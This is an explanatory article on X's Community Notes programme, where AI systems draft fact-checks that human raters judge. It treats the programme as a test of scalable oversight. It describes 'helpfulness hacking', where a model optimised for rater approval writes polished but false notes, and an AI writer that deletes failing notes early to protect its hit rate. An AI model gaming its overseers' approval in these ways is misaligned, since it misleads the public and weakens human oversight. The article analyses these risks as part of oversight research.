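# AI-written fact-checks judged by human raters as a test of scalable oversight

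## AI writes the correction and people decide whether it is shown

Community Notes is a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that attaches short, sourced corrections or context to posts that may mislead. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and X displays those that an algorithm finds are rated well by people who usually disagree. Since September 2025, language models have also been able to research posts, draft notes and submit them from their own accounts, but all the raters are still human. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that runs the programme, reports that by June 2026 X's own AI note writer alone produced 52% of the notes shown to the public.

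In this arrangement, people supervise a system in daily use that writes faster than they can check and may argue better than they do. AI safety researchers also study this kind of supervision in the laboratory.

### The life of a note

In October 2025 the American news channel MSNBC posted a clip on X of large crowds in Boston at one of the "No Kings" protests. An AI account with the alias Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the programme's top contributors, proposed a note saying that the video was really from 2017. The note was wrong. The BBC and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, both placed the video at the October protest. The Columbia Journalism Review article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes what happened next, and the case shows the stages that a note goes through.

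According to *Request a Note* (2025), any X user can question a post by pressing a button labelled "Request Community Note". After enough requests, an alert appears under the post for "top writers", contributors whose earlier notes did well with raters. Users also signal doubt by asking X's chatbot Grok in a reply whether a post is true. X gathers posts with these signals into feeds. AI note writers choose posts from the feeds, while human writers can write about any post.

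The AI then drafts the note, which X's developer documentation limits to 280 characters. The note must link to a source, and the writer must also classify the post as potentially misleading or not. The limit leaves room for a claim and a link but hardly any for the reasoning that connects them, so a rater who wants to know whether the source supports the claim has to open the source and read it.

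At this stage, only contributors can see the note (Mohammadi et al., 2026). If an AI wrote it, the rating form labels it as AI-written in a line of purple text. Raters mark the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and may add tags to explain why, such as "Incorrect information" or "Argumentative or biased language". Because they rate helpfulness rather than accuracy alone, they can mark down an accurate note for its tone or for missing the point of the post.

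The ratings give each note one of three statuses:

- "Currently Rated Helpful", or Helpful status (CRH), means that raters who normally disagree have both approved the note. X then shows it to everyone under the post. In practice a note needs at least ten ratings to get there.
- "Currently Rated Not Helpful", or Not Helpful status (CRNH), is a verdict against the note, and takes about five ratings.
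- "Needs More Ratings" (NMR) covers every note without a verdict. Some of these notes have split the raters. Others have barely had a reader: in June 2026, Miller and colleagues report, 54% of notes with this status had fewer than ten ratings.

A note can lose its Helpful status after gaining it. CJR's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note on a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy that gained Helpful status in about three hours. It returned to Needs More Ratings roughly a day later, after a Telegram channel had urged its subscribers to vote it down.

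The Boston note never reached Helpful status, so X never displayed it to the general public. But screenshots of the draft circulated, Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted tweet on them, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI account eventually acknowledged the error, with a screenshot of its own note.

The raters may have caught the mistake in the note about the Boston video, or too few of them may have looked at it. Most notes are not shown, whether they are true or false. CJR found that well over three-quarters of the notes submitted since September 2025, by people and AI alike, were still unrated. Helpful status, in turn, shows only that raters approved a note. Somebody has to check separately whether the note is true and whether those raters had the time and means to tell.

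### From Birdwatch to AI note writers

Twitter started the programme in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, he laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking and relied on the volunteers instead. Writing a note takes research and effort, so many misleading posts got no note or got one late.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, June 2025) proposed a new system in which models and people would both write notes for a single pool that only people would rate. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, and the others were academics at MIT, Harvard, Stanford and the University of Washington. The team expected models to answer misleading posts almost at once and to cover the many obscure claims that volunteers never get to. People would keep the work they do better, such as covering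 breaking news and specialist subjects and judging how readers will take an ambiguous post. Their ratings could also be used to train the models.

Li and colleagues base their proposal mainly on the argument that trust in Community Notes comes from the people who evaluate the notes and has little to do with who drafts them. If so, X can let AI write notes without losing that trust, provided the raters stay human. This argument about legitimacy is reasonable, but it leaves open whether human raters will also keep out false notes written by a skilled machine. Li and colleagues treat that as an unresolved risk.

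X opened the interface for AI note writers on 1 July 2025. Its announcement, quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), promised "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." That week, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product and a co-author of the proposal, said AI would never rate notes because models "make mistakes, they hallucinate things, they can be biased" (quoted in TheWrap, *X Says AI Will Create, But Never Rate, Community Notes*). This rule stops a faulty model from approving its own notes, but it doesn't stop the model from persuading human raters to approve them.

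X had planned for AI notes to appear in late July, according to MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X*, but the programme admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025. A variant called Collaborative Notes followed in February 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines this variant, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors revise it through ratings and written suggestions. The people who judge the text therefore also help to shape it.

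Meta, TikTok and YouTube run similar systems. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports that Meta's has more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes after a year and a half in the United States, and that a test is now starting in sixteen Latin American countries. The three companies' published terms mention no AI writers. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, lists adults and Facebook Pages as eligible contributors. Presser (2025), in *Testing a new feature to enhance content on TikTok*, limits contributors to adult users in the United States. YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* describes a pilot in which invited channel owners write the notes.

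### Two senses of scalable oversight

In AI safety, scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems whose output they could not adequately check unaided. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" can also mean overseeing a very large number of items.

Sometimes a person could judge any single item well enough, but there are too many to review. Adding reviewers helps, and so does sending them only the items that matter most. Other items are so difficult that a person with plenty of time may still get the answer wrong, because the subject is specialised or because the writer is good at making a weak case look strong. Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help much with these items, since they may all make the same mistake.

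Community Notes has both problems, the quantity of notes and the difficulty of spotting errors in them. If AI writers added a thousand notes a day, raters would have to supply at least ten thousand extra ratings to give every note a chance at Helpful status. A note might also assign a video to the wrong year and link to a genuine article about a different rally. Every part of it would look sound, and a rater would discover the error only by comparing the footage with the article. Giving each rater another hour would help somewhat, but adding a thousand raters who glance at the link and move on would not.

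Jain and colleagues point out that once AI output exceeds what people can evaluate, unreliable feedback risks rewarding behaviour that merely looks good. On X, ratings determine how much an AI writer may publish and also supply training data. When raters approve a false note, they therefore add an error to one post and also encourage more notes of the same kind.

Li and colleagues make the connection to AI safety themselves. They list "AI safety" among the three keywords of the version published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, and in the proposal they use the term scalable oversight for a specific way of helping raters. One AI would attack a note by checking its sources and searching for counter-evidence, another would defend it, and the rater would decide between them. This debate is part of their research agenda, but the rating panel at the centre of the proposal does not depend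 on it. X launched a simpler system with a varied crowd, a source link, and a rule for combining votes. The programme can show how well people judge notes with no help beyond this setup, which is worth knowing before anyone adds AI assistance.

Li and colleagues also name four risks, of which the most serious for oversight is persuasive but inaccurate notes. A model optimising for ratings may become very good at sounding neutral, moving the reader and looking well sourced. If helpfulness and accuracy do not match perfectly, raters can judge a polished but false note helpful. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and think it could grow as models improve, since a stronger model can assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim.

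AI writers may overload the raters. Even if they choose carefully which posts to write notes on, they may produce more notes than volunteers can rate, or spread the volunteers so thin that the most important notes get too little attention.

The remaining two risks are slower. Human writers may lose interest once models produce well-researched notes in bulk, and the authors suspect that a loss of writers could shrink the pool of raters too. Raters would also have fewer human-written notes to compare with the AI's. Notes may also converge on one bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, because that is what gets past raters of every persuasion. If careful and careless notes share the same even tone, raters can't use tone to tell them apart.

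### What an informative test needs

Good results alone do not show that human supervision had any effect. If an AI writer produced only accurate notes and the raters approved them all, the results would look the same whether the raters had judged each note carefully or would have approved anything. Four conditions make a test more informative.

The system under supervision should be optimised for its overseers' approval. This optimisation will tend to lead it to cases where overseers approve of something inaccurate or reject something accurate, whether or not anyone intended that. A system that only aims to be accurate has no incentive to find such cases.

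The raters should lack time or knowledge, and preferably the experimenter should know how much they lack. If they already know the answer or can look it up in seconds, their success is weak evidence about the cases where people want scalable oversight.

A test of oversight also needs a measure of truth that does not depend on the overseers, because their approval cannot show whether they were right to approve. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and obtained a reference label for each from high-quality raters. They then asked ordinary online participants to judge the same sentences with the help of a web search. The participants' individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time. Without the labels, nobody could have known that about a quarter of the judgements were wrong. But the labels were still human judgements, and it is much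 harder to get a label that everyone accepts for a political post that half the country reads differently.

Finally, the test should include an opponent who is trying to cheat. The sentences in that experiment were a realistic sample of Gemini's answers, and nobody had picked them to fool the participants. Raters will catch some accidental errors by luck, but an opponent looks for the errors that raters miss. On X, the opponent could be a developer who tunes a bot to please raters with false notes, or a group of raters who agree in advance how to vote.

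A study can be useful without meeting all four conditions. For example, a field trial may use real raters but lack a reliable measure of truth, while a laboratory experiment may have that measure but use raters with nothing at stake. So for each piece of evidence on AI-written notes, it matters which conditions held.

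## How the ratings become a decision

The bridging algorithm estimates how much of a note's approval comes from raters who share its viewpoint, and scores the note on what is left. If X instead displayed every note that a majority of raters approved, the political camp with more raters could decide which corrections the public sees. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Asterisk's interview with the people who built the system, Keith Coleman recalls that COVID-19 was a polarising subject in early 2020, and that the team wanted something on it that people who normally disagree would still find helpful. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting method. X publishes the code and daily files of notes and ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation.

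### A model of who approves of what

The algorithm converts each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then fits a model that predicts the number a given rater u will assign to a given note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The algorithm has to estimate every term on the right:

- μ is the general tendency of raters to approve of notes.
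- i_u is the leniency of this rater. It is positive for someone who marks almost everything helpful and negative for someone hard to please.
- i_n is the helpfulness score of the note, the number that matters most for display.
- f_u is the rater factor, which places the rater on the main axis of disagreement.
- f_n is the note factor, which places the note on the same axis.

The product f_u·f_n represents shared viewpoint. If a note has a factor of +0.8, the model predicts 0.4 more approval from a rater at +0.5 and 0.4 less from a rater at −0.5. If a note has a factor of zero, raters' viewpoints don't affect its predicted approval.

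Raters who approve and reject the same notes end up with similar factors, without anyone labeling them as left or right. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that reversing the sign of every factor would leave every prediction unchanged, so a positive factor does not stand for any particular camp. On American political posts, though, the factors have tended to follow the divide between left and right.

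### Fitting the model

Many combinations of values would predict the ratings about equally well. The algorithm looks for the combination that makes this total as small as possible, summed over all the ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15·(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03·(f_u² + f_n²)

The first part measures the model's prediction error. The rest penalizes large values, which keeps the model from overfitting when there is little data. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the weights as 0.15 on i_n and 0.03 on f_n. Because the weight on i_n is five times larger, the algorithm can explain approval by shared viewpoint with a smaller penalty than by helpfulness. A note therefore gets a high score only when viewpoint cannot account for the approval.

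Under the basic display rule, a note is shown if its helpfulness score i_n is above 0.40 and its note factor f_n is between −0.5 and +0.5. The limit on f_n keeps even a well-liked note hidden if its appeal is too lopsided.

For example, if μ is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of zero, and everyone marks the note helpful, the model must account for the remaining 0.8 of each rating.

Suppose all the raters are at +0.5. The error in each prediction is then e = 0.8 − i_n − 0.5·f_n. The total is lowest when e = 0.15·i_n and 0.5·e = 0.03·f_n, because otherwise a small change in i_n or f_n would reduce it further. These equations make f_n 2.5 times as large as i_n, which gives i_n ≈ 0.33 and f_n ≈ 0.83. The note therefore fails both conditions, even though every rater approved of it.

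If half the raters are instead at +0.5 and half at −0.5, a nonzero note factor would improve the predictions for one half and worsen them for the other, so f_n is 0. The score i_n alone then has to account for the ratings. Solving 0.8 − i_n = 0.15·i_n gives i_n ≈ 0.70, so X would display the note.

The penalties have to be unequal for the note with one-sided support to fail. If both weights were 0.15, that note would get a score of about 0.57 and a factor of about 0.29, and it would pass.

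The same arithmetic works for other panels:

| Raters | Share who approve | i_n | f_n | Meets the display rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at +0.5; all approve | 100% | 0.33 | 0.83 | No |
| Half on each side; all approve | 100% | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |
| 80% at +0.5, 20% at −0.5; all approve | 100% | 0.66 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 80% at +0.5 approve; 20% at −0.5 reject | 80% | 0.28 | 0.91 | No |
| Half on each side; 70% of each side approve | 70% | 0.43 | 0 | Yes |

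A note that 70% of each side likes therefore beats a note that one side likes unanimously. The table also shows that a note may need little cross-party support. In a panel of ten, approval from two people on the other side raises the score from 0.33 to 0.66. If those two only glanced at the note, it may appear to have broad agreement after very little checking.

These figures hold the raters' values fixed. In a real run, the algorithm estimates raters and notes together, so each rating also changes the algorithm's estimate of the rater who gave it.

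### Whose ratings count

X adds rules to this core. A note that repeatedly receives the same critical tags needs a score of 0.50 instead of 0.40. A note with Helpful status keeps it until its score falls 0.01 below the threshold, so that tiny score changes do not make it repeatedly lose and regain that status. X also runs separate versions of the model for particular topics and groups of raters.

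The algorithm also filters raters. According to Truong and colleagues, it discards the ratings of anyone who matches its note statuses less than two-thirds of the time, then fits the model again without them. This removes careless raters, but it judges them by agreement with the eventual outcome. It could therefore also exclude a specialist who rates correctly but mostly rates notes in a field where the crowd is often wrong.

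The core model gives the remaining raters equal weight after subtracting their leniency and viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues consider this a weakness, because someone who opens and reads the source has the same influence on the score as someone who judges by the tone of the first line. They propose an extra number for each rater that measures how closely that person's ratings have followed the scores of other notes, after allowing for viewpoint. Raters with higher numbers would count for more.

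Goyal and colleagues tested the change on about 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, the new version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard model. Accuracy here means closeness to the score a note settles at once it has plenty of ratings, and they acknowledge that no ground truth exists for a note's quality. Their method finds raters who anticipate the consensus, which may or may not come from careful checking.

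New raters raise a different problem because the algorithm has little data on them. The penalty keeps their factors near zero, so the model treats them as politically neutral. It then can't attribute their approval of a note to viewpoint, and more of that approval goes into the note's helpfulness score. In the worked example, a panel of raters all at zero would give the note 0.70, just as a balanced panel does. Goyal and colleagues call this default both a strength and a vulnerability. It prevents the factors of occasional raters from being mostly noise, but it also means the model can't distinguish raters it has little data on from raters who are politically independent.

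### What few ratings do to a score

The placement of the penalty in the formula determines whether a note with few ratings starts at a disadvantage. Truong and colleagues put the penalty inside the sum over ratings, so it is added again for each of a note's ratings, while Goyal and colleagues add it once per note.

If the penalty on a note is applied once for every rating, the errors and the penalty grow in proportion. A note that a balanced panel unanimously approves therefore scores 0.70 whether it has five ratings or five hundred.

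If the note pays only once, and the viewpoint term is settled, the formula of Goyal and colleagues becomes

i_n = (sum of the adjusted ratings) ÷ (number of ratings + penalty)

where an adjusted rating is what remains after subtracting μ, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint. The penalty in the denominator pulls the score towards zero, and its pull weakens as ratings accumulate. How much this matters depends on its size. With a penalty of 0.15, five approvals worth 0.8 each give 4 ÷ 5.15, or 0.78, and five hundred give 0.80. The disadvantage would be real but trivial.

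A third possibility reconciles the two formulas, and programmers often write models of this kind that way. The program takes the average squared error over all ratings and adds 0.15 times the average squared score over all notes. Each note then pays once, but the payment works out at 0.15 times the average number of ratings per note. The simulated data of Truong and colleagues, which they built to resemble X's, have about 92 ratings per note. The effective penalty is then about 13.8, and the same unanimous, balanced note scores as follows:

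| Ratings so far | Penalty per rating | Penalty of 0.15 once per note | Averaged penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.40 (just above the threshold) |
| 92 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The averaged version best fits what happens on X. The program scores notes once they have five ratings, but in practice a note needs at least ten to gain Helpful status. Under either of the other versions, five approvals from a balanced panel would be enough. Under the averaged version, the note in this example crosses the threshold at fourteen ratings, or somewhat fewer if notes have fewer ratings on average. The averaged version also fits how quickly notes get Not Helpful status. A note with a factor of zero gets that status once its score drops below −0.05, and five unanimous rejections would take it to about −0.053. This is an inference from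 outcomes, and some of X's additional rules could also hold notes back, but the averaged penalty is the most likely explanation.

The penalty is cautious because it stops a handful of early enthusiasts from publishing a note. But an excellent note with eight approvals from a balanced panel would also stay hidden, just as a false one would.

### A simulation with honest raters

Measuring how often the algorithm makes the wrong decision requires knowing the right one, so Truong and colleagues simulated both the notes and the raters. They gave each note a "true" helpfulness and a "true" factor, gave each rater a leniency and a factor, and generated ratings from those values with some random variation. They then ran X's open-source code on the ratings and compared its decisions with the decisions that the true values would have produced.

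The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. The researchers matched the spread of ratings across notes and raters to X's records, where some notes get many ratings and many get almost none. They also tuned the simulated raters to reproduce the overall mix of ratings on X, which is 59.6% helpful, 37.4% not helpful and 3.0% somewhat helpful. Some simulations include raters who vote in bad faith, but the results here assume that all raters are honest.

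In an easy preliminary test, 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes. The algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and only 7.0% of the notes it displayed were unhelpful. In the main simulations, which used a realistic, patchy spread of ratings, Truong and colleagues report that over 40% of helpful notes went undisplayed in every condition they compared, although their discussion gives 30–40% for the most favourable one. Patchy ratings are probably the main reason for the difference from the preliminary test, but the notes in the main simulations also varied more in helpfulness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

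The error rates depended heavily on the population:

- When raters differed widely in leniency, more than 80% of helpful notes went undisplayed. With few ratings per note, the algorithm probably struggles to tell a good note from a run of generous raters.
- When the notes fell into two distant political camps, almost 80% of the displayed notes were unhelpful.
- When people mostly rated notes from their own side, both kinds of error increased. When they mostly rated notes from the other side, both decreased, though the algorithm still left many helpful notes undisplayed.
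- When the raters themselves were more polarised, a smaller share of the displayed notes was unhelpful. Approval from both sides is stronger evidence when the sides are further apart.

The figure of almost 80% may overstate the problem. Truong and colleagues count a note as unhelpful if its true helpfulness is below 0.40 or its true factor is above 0.5 or below -0.5. When they push the two camps of notes far apart, most notes exceed the factor limit by construction, however informative they are. The few that X's code displays are then likely to be notes whose slant it has underestimated. The share of all unhelpful notes that were displayed rarely rose above 20% in any condition.

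Many mistakes were also small. In the baseline condition, the average true helpfulness of the displayed notes was only about 1% below that of the notes that deserved display. A note with a true helpfulness of 0.39 that the algorithm scores at 0.41 counts as an error, but readers would hardly notice the difference.

It is hard to say which of these conditions resembles X. The mix of ratings on X narrows down the average leniency of raters and the average helpfulness of notes, but it fits a wide range of polarisation and of variation in leniency between raters. The simulation shows that the algorithm can miss most helpful notes even when everyone is honest, but not how many it misses on X.

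The deeper limit is that "true helpfulness" is a number the researchers drew from a bell curve. It doesn't depend on whether any statement is correct, since the simulated notes contain no statements. The simulated raters also perceive this number directly, apart from their bias and some noise. The experiment measures how well the algorithm recovers what raters would collectively think of a note if the data were complete. It favors X in one respect, because the ratings follow the same one-axis model that the algorithm assumes, while real people also disagree by nationality, age, religion and expertise. Truong and colleagues therefore call it the most basic test the algorithm should pass.

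### Agreement and truth

The helpfulness score measures approval that a single axis of disagreement cannot explain. The formula includes no information about the post, the source or the facts. Wojcik and colleagues wanted to select notes that are both "objectively informative and subjectively helpful", but the algorithm receives only raters' subjective judgments, so it can select for accuracy only as far as raters reward it.

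There are good reasons to think that groups of raters often judge accuracy well. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which politically balanced groups of ordinary people identified misinformation about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. The theoretical argument goes back to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Partisanship undermines this independence because people on the same side make the same mistakes. Bridging partly corrects for this by requiring approval from people whose political mistakes should point in opposite directions.

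The repair fails when a true note contradicts something one side firmly believes. Suppose a note accurately reports an election result that supporters of the losing side reject. One side approves of the note and the other does not, so the algorithm attributes the approval to viewpoint. In the worked example, such a note scored 0.28 with 80% of raters in favour. The algorithm cannot use the ratings alone to distinguish this note from propaganda that only one side likes.

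Bridging also does not protect against mistakes that both sides make. People of every political persuasion may share a popular misconception, lack the same specialist knowledge, or trust a respectable link without opening it. The only term in the model that can absorb these shared errors is the helpfulness score. If everyone on a balanced panel accepts a note that gives the wrong year for a video, the note scores 0.70, the same as an accurate note with the same ratings.

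## How the AI note writers work and what they learn from raters

Because X publishes its ratings and scoring code, a developer can estimate how raters will receive a note before any of them has seen it. The developer can then have a model write many drafts and submit only the most promising one. De, Bakker and two colleagues tested this approach in *Supernotes* (2024), ten months before X accepted its first AI writer. All four later co-wrote the proposal to open Community Notes to AI.

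### A hundred drafts and a simulated jury

De and colleagues wanted to make use of notes that had been neither accepted nor rejected. On 91% of the posts for which volunteers had proposed a note, no note gained enough support for X to display it. They suspected that many notes sounded too partisan and that the useful facts were often spread across several notes. For instance, one post said President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One volunteer explained that a president lacks the authority, another simply wrote that he wasn't going to do it, and a third cited a plan to keep medical debt off credit reports. The "Supernote" combined the first and third notes in neutral language.

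The system produced it in four steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidates for each post, working from different selections of the notes that volunteers had already proposed.
2. A filter removed candidates that contained slanted language, speculation, more than 280 characters or any link that no volunteer had supplied.
3. A second model predicted how a jury of real raters, drawn at random from X's records, would mark each remaining candidate.
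4. The program converted the predicted marks into a helpfulness score by X's own method and kept the candidate with the highest score.

In the third step, the prediction model receives 512 numbers that represent the text of the post, another 512 for the text of the note, and two for the rater, which are the leniency and the rater factor that X's algorithm has already estimated. It then calculates the probability of each of the three possible marks. De and colleagues drew a mark at random using those probabilities, because always taking the most likely mark would have produced too many "helpful" marks and inflated the scores.

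The model was trained and tested on 2.1 million ratings. On ratings it had not seen, it had an AUC of 0.85 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1). The simulated jury picked the note that real raters liked best on 70% of posts, but on only about half of the posts with more than three notes.

De and colleagues then recruited participants to compare notes on 100 posts, without telling them which note was which. The participants chose the Supernote over the best existing note 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up, they found it more helpful than a plain summary 61.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the Supernotes and the summaries, so the difference shows how much the scoring and filtering added.

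The experiment measured which notes raters preferred, and nobody checked whether the winning notes were more accurate. The ban on new links limited the possible damage, because a Supernote could only rearrange evidence that people had already found. The AI writers now on X do their own research and have no such limit.

### Entry checks and feeds

Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can register an AI note writer, provided the account does not already belong to a Community Notes contributor. Before raters see anything it writes, the account has to pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent test notes, which Miller and colleagues describe:

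- At least 95% of the links, or 48 of the 50, must open.
- A classifier must clear at least 98% of the notes, or 49 of the 50, of harassment and abuse.
- A small language model called ClaimOpinion scores each note on whether it addresses the claims in the post and keeps opinion out. At least 15 of the 50 must score above the bottom fifth of notes that have gained Helpful status, and no more than 15 may score below the bottom twentieth.

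X trained ClaimOpinion, the third check, on raters' past tags and verdicts, so it already predicts whether raters will approve a note. None of the three checks compares the note with its source. A note that links to a working page on the wrong subject would pass the first check, and one that confidently states a falsehood in neutral language could pass the other two.

Few developers fail the checks. Of the 65 accounts that had begun the process by June 2026, 32 went on to publish a note for raters, and 19 of those were still active. Of the remaining 33 accounts, 13 never submitted 50 test notes, 15 passed but never published, and only five failed on ClaimOpinion.

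AI writers can choose posts only from X's feeds, which differ in how much doubt users must have expressed about a post:

| Feed | Signal needed | Posts per day | Median age of post | Share of posts with a Helpful human note that the feed covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests for a note | 428 | 604 minutes | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests for a note | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 52.5% |
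| XL | One request | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign, such as a user asking Grok whether the post is true | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 73.4% |

X also weighs requests by how often the same user's earlier requests led to Helpful notes. A post usually enters the XXL feed first and moves towards the Small feed as users express more doubt. A writer that waits for the Small feed therefore gets posts that are more likely to need a note, but about ten hours after publication. A tenth of the posts in the XXL feed are no more than nine minutes old.

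A new writer starts with the Small feed. To use the others, it must have at least 100 notes and a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% of its notes can have Not Helpful status. To use the XXL feed, it must also have at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones over the past 90 days.

### The hit rate and the quota

The hit rate measures a writer's record with raters:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) ÷ all counted notes

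X normally calculates a writer's hit rate over a 14-day window, counting only notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings. A note with few ratings and no verdict therefore doesn't affect the hit rate, but one that split the raters pulls it towards zero.

If a writer has 200 counted notes, of which 30 are Helpful and 10 Not Helpful, its hit rate is (30 − 10) ÷ 200, or 10%. That allows it 50 notes a day. With 50 Helpful and 10 Not Helpful, the hit rate is 20% and the limit rises to 500 a day. Twenty more approvals have multiplied the quota by ten, because the limit climbs faster as the hit rate goes up:

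| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Gain from each further percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 7 |
| 10% | 50 | 30 |
| 15% | 200 | 60 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 0 |

One more approval lets a writer with 200 counted notes and a hit rate just above 15% write 30 more notes every day. Raters' approval earns the same reward whether the note is true or false.

Several limits slow the growth of a writer's daily quota. A writer with fewer than 20 notes may write at most ten a day, however good its record. No writer may exceed five times its daily average over the past 30 days, so one that has averaged 20 notes a day can write at most 100 a day at first, even with a hit rate of 20%. The quota also falls quickly when quality drops. If three of a writer's last five verdicts were Not Helpful, it may write only five notes a day, and if eight of the last ten were, it may write only two.

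Most human note writers don't meet the standard set for AI writers. Among human-written notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful. The hit rate, which is the first share minus the second, is therefore 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would be limited to five notes a day.

### Inside the Community Writer

X operates the Community Writer, which produces about half of all displayed notes and has to meet the same quota. Miller and colleagues designed it to get as many notes as possible to Helpful status from a given number of ratings. The code is public, and they froze the system from 2 to 29 June 2026 to measure a stable version.

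The writer first chooses which posts to work on, using a component called the Notable Post Model. This model estimates the chance that a post will end up with a Helpful note, whoever writes it. It considers the post's text, age and language, how many people have viewed and shared it, and how earlier notes on the same author's posts fared. Posts with a small audience score low because they are unlikely to attract ten raters. False posts on subjects where accurate notes regularly split the raters probably score low too, because the model learned from whether past posts got a Helpful note, and many posts on those subjects did not.

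Two models then research each remaining post and draft notes. One is Grok 4.20, a general model with long instructions on what makes a note convincing, concise and well sourced. The other is CN Grok, a version of Grok with short instructions and extra training on Community Notes data. Both can search the web and X and look at images and video, and both may decline to write a note if the post needs no correction or they cannot find a good source. Each writes up to three drafts, and the ClaimOpinion model picks each model's best draft. The design resembles Supernotes but uses three drafts instead of a hundred and a single prediction instead of a simulated jury.

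The surviving drafts go to three "rejectors", each of which can stop a note:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is another specially trained Grok model. It predicts whether the note will gain Helpful status on that particular post, and it can use the same research tools as the writers. The system samples it five times, and sets a lower bar for posts where more users have asked for a note.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the writer's 100 latest Helpful notes and its 100 latest failures. It stops drafts that repeat a specific, identifiable mistake.
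- The Screenshot Rejector checks sources for notes on posts with pictures or video. It receives images of the post and of the full linked pages. If a note asserts that a clip is old, the linked page must contain exactly the same clip.

This last kind of check should catch errors like the one in the note about the Boston protest, because a page from 2017 could not contain footage filmed in 2025.

If notes from both models pass, the system submits CN Grok's. On a random tenth of posts in June, it could also submit Grok 4.20's note, which gives X a fair comparison of the two models.

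The writer returns to some posts. If it first looked at a post less than 45 minutes after publication, it may try again 45 minutes later, when more users may have asked for a note or suggested a source. If it has submitted a note that is not yet Helpful, it drafts a revision after one hour and again after three. A fourth rejector lets the revision through only if it differs meaningfully from the original, for example by adding a better source or cutting an unsupported claim.

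After submission, the Deletion Model checks a note's ratings every 60 seconds. X's interface gives established writers running counts of each type of mark and of raters' critical tags, grouped by whether the rater's factor is negative, neutral or positive. These counts show the model whether early objections come from one group of raters or several. If the model is very confident that a note will fail, it deletes the note after three or four ratings. Otherwise it waits for at least five.

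A note needs about five ratings to get Not Helpful status, so the writer often deletes a failing note before raters have formally rejected it. The deleted note still counts as a submission in the hit rate, but the writer avoids the deduction for a Not Helpful verdict. Deletion also saves raters' time, though three or four raters can cause the deletion of a note that a larger panel might have approved.

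### From 682,889 posts to 946 notes

The XXL feed shows how much of the selection happens before any rater is involved. Over the four weeks in June, Miller and colleagues counted the posts that survived each stage:

| Stage | Posts remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | |
| Kept by the Notable Post Model | 116,649 | 17% |
| Given a draft note | 76,787 | 66% |
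| Given a note that went to raters | 8,981 | 12% |
| Given a note that reached Helpful status | 946 | 11% |

About one post in 720 got a displayed note from the writer. The automatic filters stopped the notes on 67,806 of the 76,787 posts that had a draft. Notes on another 8,035 posts passed the filters, but raters either withheld approval or did not get to them.

The filters make sense as a way to limit volunteers' workload. If raters had received a note for every one of those posts, they would have needed to submit at least 768,000 ratings to give each note a chance of Helpful status. For the 8,981 that went forward, 90,000 ratings were enough.

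But the filters also discard posts that people want to correct. The XXL feed included 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note gained Helpful status. The Notable Post Model then cut this to 55.8%, dropping about a quarter of such posts in the feed.

The writer's success rate also depends on where X sets the thresholds. Across the four main feeds, between 7.9% and 10.5% of the posts with a submitted note received a Helpful one, although the feeds contain very different proportions of misleading posts. The rates are similar because the writer applies stricter thresholds to the larger feeds. Stricter thresholds everywhere would probably raise the approval rate further without any change in how carefully people rate. In Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, published in May 2026, Keith Coleman argued that the growing number of AI notes on X shows that people value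 them. The growth does show that raters approve of many AI notes, but an automated system had already selected those notes for their predicted approval.

### Training on community feedback

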